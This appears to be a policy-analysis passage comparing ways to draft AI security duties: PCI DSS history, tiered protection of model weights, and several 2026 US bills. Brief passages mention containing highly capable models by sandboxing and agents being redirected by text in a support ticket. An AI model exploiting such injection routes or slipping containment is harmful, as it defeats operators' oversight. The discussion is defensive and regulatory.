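Drafters can write the same security duty as a required action, a required result, or a level of protection that rises with the danger of the model. The choice affects what the duty costs, how easily an operator can avoid it, and how soon it goes out of date.

### Three clauses for one duty

Suppose a legislature wants to keep strangers away from AI servers. Each of these clauses could apply to the example service:

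| Method | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Named control | "The operator shall scan every server on its list from outside its network at least every 7 days." |
| Required result | "No server that runs or stores a model may answer requests from the internet without checking who sent them." |
| Level by danger | "A public institute shall give each model a hazard level from 1 to 4. The operator of a level 3 model shall protect its servers and weights against criminal groups and its own staff." |

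The extra server that an engineer started by hand one Wednesday wasn't on the company's list and answered prompts without a login, and nobody noticed until Monday. The company would still have complied with the scanning clause, because it scanned every listed server on time. Changing "on its list" to "that it owns or rents" would make the clause cover such servers, although one could still stay open for a week between scans.

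The company was in breach of the result clause from Wednesday, and an inspector could have proved it with one connection attempt. But a mistake that lasts ten minutes is also a breach, and a company that expects a penalty for every open server it finds has a reason not to look for them.

Under the level clause, neither side can be sure whether the company complies. If the institute hasn't tested the model yet, the company has no level to meet. If the model is at level 3, experts could disagree about whether one stray server makes the company's protection against criminals inadequate.

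| | Scan every 7 days | No open server | Protection by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Dated scan reports settle the question | One connection attempt settles it, if the clause defines the identity check | Depends on the model's test results and the wording of each level |
| Cost | Predictable, but heavy for small networks | Low for an operator with few servers | High, because someone must test each model, but harmless models avoid the costly controls |
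| Evasion | Leave servers off the list, or ignore the results | Give every customer the same password | Test the model badly, or improve it after the test |
| Ageing | The interval becomes too long as attackers get faster | The result stays valid, though login methods age | The tests and levels need regular revision |

### Two decades of PCI DSS

The payment-card standard PCI DSS is the best-known set of detailed security rules that private companies enforce by contract. The card networks published it in December 2004, and it now contains more than 200 requirements. If a shop breaks the rules, the network can charge the shop's bank, which recovers the money from the shop.

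Many companies don't stay compliant between yearly assessments. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that 20% were fully compliant at an interim check in 2014, 55% in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. The sample changed from year to year and wasn't random, so the figures are only a rough guide to businesses in general.

Full compliance is also a demanding measure. If a company had an independent 99.5% chance of meeting each of 250 requirements, its chance of meeting all of them would be:

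0.995^250 = 29%

When compliance rates are low, many of the companies that fail may therefore meet nearly every requirement. A customer learns little from the words "not compliant", because the failure could be a late training course or an open database.

Target was not the first certified company to have a serious breach. The card processor Heartland Payment Systems passed its assessment in April 2008, the same year that intruders copied about 130 million unencrypted card numbers from its internal network. PCI DSS required encryption only when card data crossed open, public networks, so the rule did not cover that internal network.

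Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the theft became public. If card networks withdraw certificates after breaches, nobody can fairly count how many compliant companies lose data. These cases don't show whether PCI DSS reduced theft overall, because that would take a comparison with similar companies that didn't follow it.

The standard has also been slow to drop outdated technology. Researchers broke WEP, an early form of Wi-Fi encryption, in 2001. PCI DSS let companies with existing WEP networks keep using it, with added protection, until 30 June 2010.

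Version 4.0, published in 2022, made the standard more flexible. For most requirements, it also states an objective that a company can meet with its own control instead of the prescribed one. The company must document and test that control, and an assessor designs a separate test. Companies that assess themselves can't use this option, which makes sense because nobody else would check the substitute.

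Since 2010, Nevada law has required businesses that accept payment cards to follow the "current version" of PCI DSS. This keeps technical details out of the statute, and the legal duty changes whenever the standard does. The drawback is that the private council that writes the standard decides what the law requires.

### A combined clause for open servers

A drafter can make the result the duty and use a named control to decide when an honest mistake is excusable. For the example service, the clauses could be:

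1. No machine that runs the operator's model or holds its secret weights may answer requests from the internet unless the sender presents a credential of its own.
2. The operator shall check every internet address it owns or rents at least once a day. The authority may shorten this interval.
3. The operator has not breached clause 1 if it made these checks, closed the machine within 48 hours of its opening and recorded the event.

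A daily check of every address would have found the engineer's server by Thursday. Closing it on Friday morning would have met the deadline, but leaving it open until Monday would be a breach. The 48 hours start when the server is opened, so an operator gains nothing by looking late. The third clause also removes the reason not to look, because a company that searches and acts quickly faces no penalty.

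Weights need a different approach, because the right protection depends on who would want to steal them. A small translation model doesn't need the same protection as a model that can break into networks. For weights, requiring a level of protection is worth the extra cost of testing, but the rule should name the tests that prove each level. Otherwise, operators will decide for themselves what "protected against criminal groups" means.

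### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Several US proposals would create new duties for AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of one, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they follow the plans. The draft's security provisions are mild, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* lists voluntary guidelines from a federal centre and a study of how developers protect model weights.

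The sponsors then split the draft. Eleven AI bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

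The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 compute threshold as the state laws. A large developer's framework would have to cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The word "nonpublic" avoids the ambiguity of "unreleased" in the state laws. The clause does not specify any control or result, so the strength of the duty would depend on regulations. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue these minimum requirements for the frameworks and would review them every year.

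The bill would also close a gap in the states' reporting rules. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened, even if nobody was harmed. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. If one dollar equaled one euro, a violation lasting 41 days could cost the large developer in the earlier example $41 million, more than the €40 million a year it would spend protecting its weights.

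Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face a stricter check. At least every six months, a licensed verification organisation would judge whether their safeguards were adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is an odd test for the security of stored weights, because a developer could argue that a very useful model justifies weaker protection.

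The text of 22 July also mistakenly refers to "subsection (l) of section 2" for the compute threshold. The definitions in section 2 are numbered from 1 to 22, and there is no subsection (l).

### Reviews before release and other proposals

The American AI Security Act would require the government to review AI models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

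The NSA's review covers what a model can do. A recommendation might include stronger protection for the weights, but an attacker can steal a model months before its developer submits it. The review therefore can't replace a duty that applies throughout training.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill whose text had not yet been published. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays terms that Reuters obtained from two aides and other unnamed sources. Developers would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in court. A duty of care is the broadest form of result clause, and developers might learn what it required for stored weights only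 after a court case.

An unsigned November paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), makes the fullest case for AI hazard levels. It proposes that the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define the levels and the safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies with the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards protected each model from theft and misuse.

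| Proposal | Security duty | Who sets the standard | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Voluntary guidelines; a study of weight protection | A federal standards centre | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Published framework that covers nonpublic weights | Commerce Department, by regulation | In a House committee |
| American AI Security Act | Whatever the NSA recommends after its review | Commerce Department, with the Defense Department and the NSA | Before two House committees |
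| Senate draft | Duty of care against catastrophic risks | Still under negotiation | No published text in September |
| November paper | Safeguards for each hazard level, including against theft | NIST with laboratories and agencies | A paper, with no bill text |

Other competing texts include a set of principles from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, covered in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

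Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring finds support for frontier safety rules in both parties but considers their scope and timing uncertain under a divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Cruz told reporters he hoped both parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. For now, the example service should follow these bills but doesn't have to comply with them.

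### Established practice or rules written for AI

Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, want legislators to concentrate on "immediate, demonstrated risks" and on closing gaps in existing law. They worry about developers and deployers that take unreasonable risks with the public's security. A mandatory sandbox would fit this approach. The clause could say: "No one may run an agent on a task likely to damage other people's systems unless technical barriers keep the agent from reaching them."

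That clause does not need a definition of a frontier model or a measure of danger beyond the task itself. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have breached it when they ran the tests that let their agents reach real systems.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says in effect that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, accepts that conventional security is fundamental but recommends that developers combine it with practices specific to AI.

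EFF has the stronger argument about servers. Closing open ports, removing unsafe file formats and repairing known flaws is ordinary security work, and a rule requiring it would also protect the hospital. Ordinary practice is less helpful for weights and agents because it doesn't specify how much data may leave a network that holds a one-terabyte model, or what to do when a sentence in a support ticket can redirect an agent. Drafters can start with established practice and add AI-specific duties for these two problems.

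### Whether protection should rise with capability

The argument for levels is that a single standard is either too weak for the most dangerous models or too expensive for the rest. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* points out that the United States already sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories and biological laboratories into safety levels. Developers have started to do something similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds and weight security among the elements they share. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a recent example of such a policy.

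The comparison with nuclear material is weak because an inspector can weigh radioactive material, but a model's danger depends on its tools, its instructions and the skill of the people who test it. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, head of the security company Sequretek, made a related objection to Anthropic's proposals for slowing AI development. He noted that the capability measures such rules need are still in development, and argued that nobody can enforce a threshold until those measures exist.

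This objection is stronger against blocking a release than against protecting weights. If a test overstates a model's danger, the developer could lose its product if the release is blocked, while stricter weight protection would only add some expense and inconvenience. A rule could therefore place every untested model above a certain size at a high security level and let the developer present evidence for a lower one. FedRAMP's default on automated attacks works the same way.

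The company shouldn't run the only test, because weak testing would lower its costs. It should also have to repeat the test after major changes, since more training or new tools can make a model more dangerous even if its name stays the same.

### Small operators and open-source projects

Named controls can be hardest on the smallest operators. Suppose the example service spends two hours a week scanning its 25 machines and reading the results, and the hospital spends one hour a week doing the same for its single server. That is about 4 hours per machine each year for the service and 52 for the hospital. The result clause takes the hospital much less time, because it can block outside access once and run a short automatic test every day.

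Most of the US bills avoid this problem by exempting small companies, but this can also exempt dangerous ones. To count as large under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on a model, used it only in-house and earned nothing would have no duty to publish a framework for protecting the weights, although they would be very attractive to a thief. Anthropic's framework would cover this laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year, because the framework applies to developers with either high revenue or high spending. Requiring only one of the two is the better choice for a weight-security duty.

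The volunteers who maintain open-source software need money more than they need another requirement. FedScoop reported that the Great American AI Act would let CISA award grants to maintainers of widely used projects for patches, maintenance and security audits. A new rule should also exempt published weights from any duty to keep weights secret, as the FRONTIER Act does with the word "nonpublic".

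### Federal override of state law

Both Obernolte's draft and the FRONTIER Act would override some state laws. Supporters want one national standard. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warning of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws." It also quotes the union federation AFL-CIO, which opposes limiting states' power to legislate, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who says state legislators have acted as a backstop while Congress stalled.

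Earlier attempts to override state AI laws failed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a moratorium to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The June draft's override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, whereas the FRONTIER Act's has no end date.

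The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Because the list leaves out direct security duties, a state could arguably still require developers to encrypt their weights, but it could not require an outside audit to verify the encryption. California's November recommendations would conflict with the bill because they include independent testing and wider incident reporting, as Random Lengths News reported.

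The override also covers more companies than the federal duties. It bars state reporting rules for security incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty to report starts at 10^26 operations. If a thief copied the example service's weights, no state could require a report under a law aimed at AI developers, and the federal act wouldn't require one either. General laws, such as those on breaches of personal data, would still apply.

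ARI, the group that Carson leads, signed a letter with Consumer Reports and other organisations asking the Senate for a federal minimum that states can exceed (ARI, 2026). A federal minimum of this kind works better for controls than for paperwork. A developer that meets the strictest state's encryption rule will usually meet the others too, but separate reporting forms and deadlines add work without improving protection. Congress could require one federal report, give every state a copy and leave states free to demand stronger controls. The FRONTIER Act already lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and sue over violations.

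### Operators that only serve models

Thresholds based on training compute can miss companies that hold dangerous models without having trained them. Suppose a cloud company licenses a secret model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and runs a copy on each of twenty servers. The FRONTIER Act's duties fall only on a company that trained a frontier model or started to, so they wouldn't cover the cloud company. The developer would still have to cover its nonpublic weights in its framework, so it would probably pass some duties on to the cloud company by contract. If the cloud company broke that contract, the authority would have no direct claim against it.

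*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that developers' frameworks and government thresholds set out what a developer must do as its models become more capable, but include little about who else may obtain those capabilities.

The threshold can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it. If better training methods produced the same capabilities with a fifth of the compute, a model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations would take 4 × 10^25, fall below the threshold and no longer be covered by the act.

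A drafter can avoid both problems by basing each duty on what the operator holds or runs. Anyone who holds a copy of secret weights would have to protect them, at a level that depends on the model's capabilities. Anyone who runs a model server would have to block unauthorized access to it. The cloud company would then have both duties, while the hospital, which uses an open model, would have only the second.
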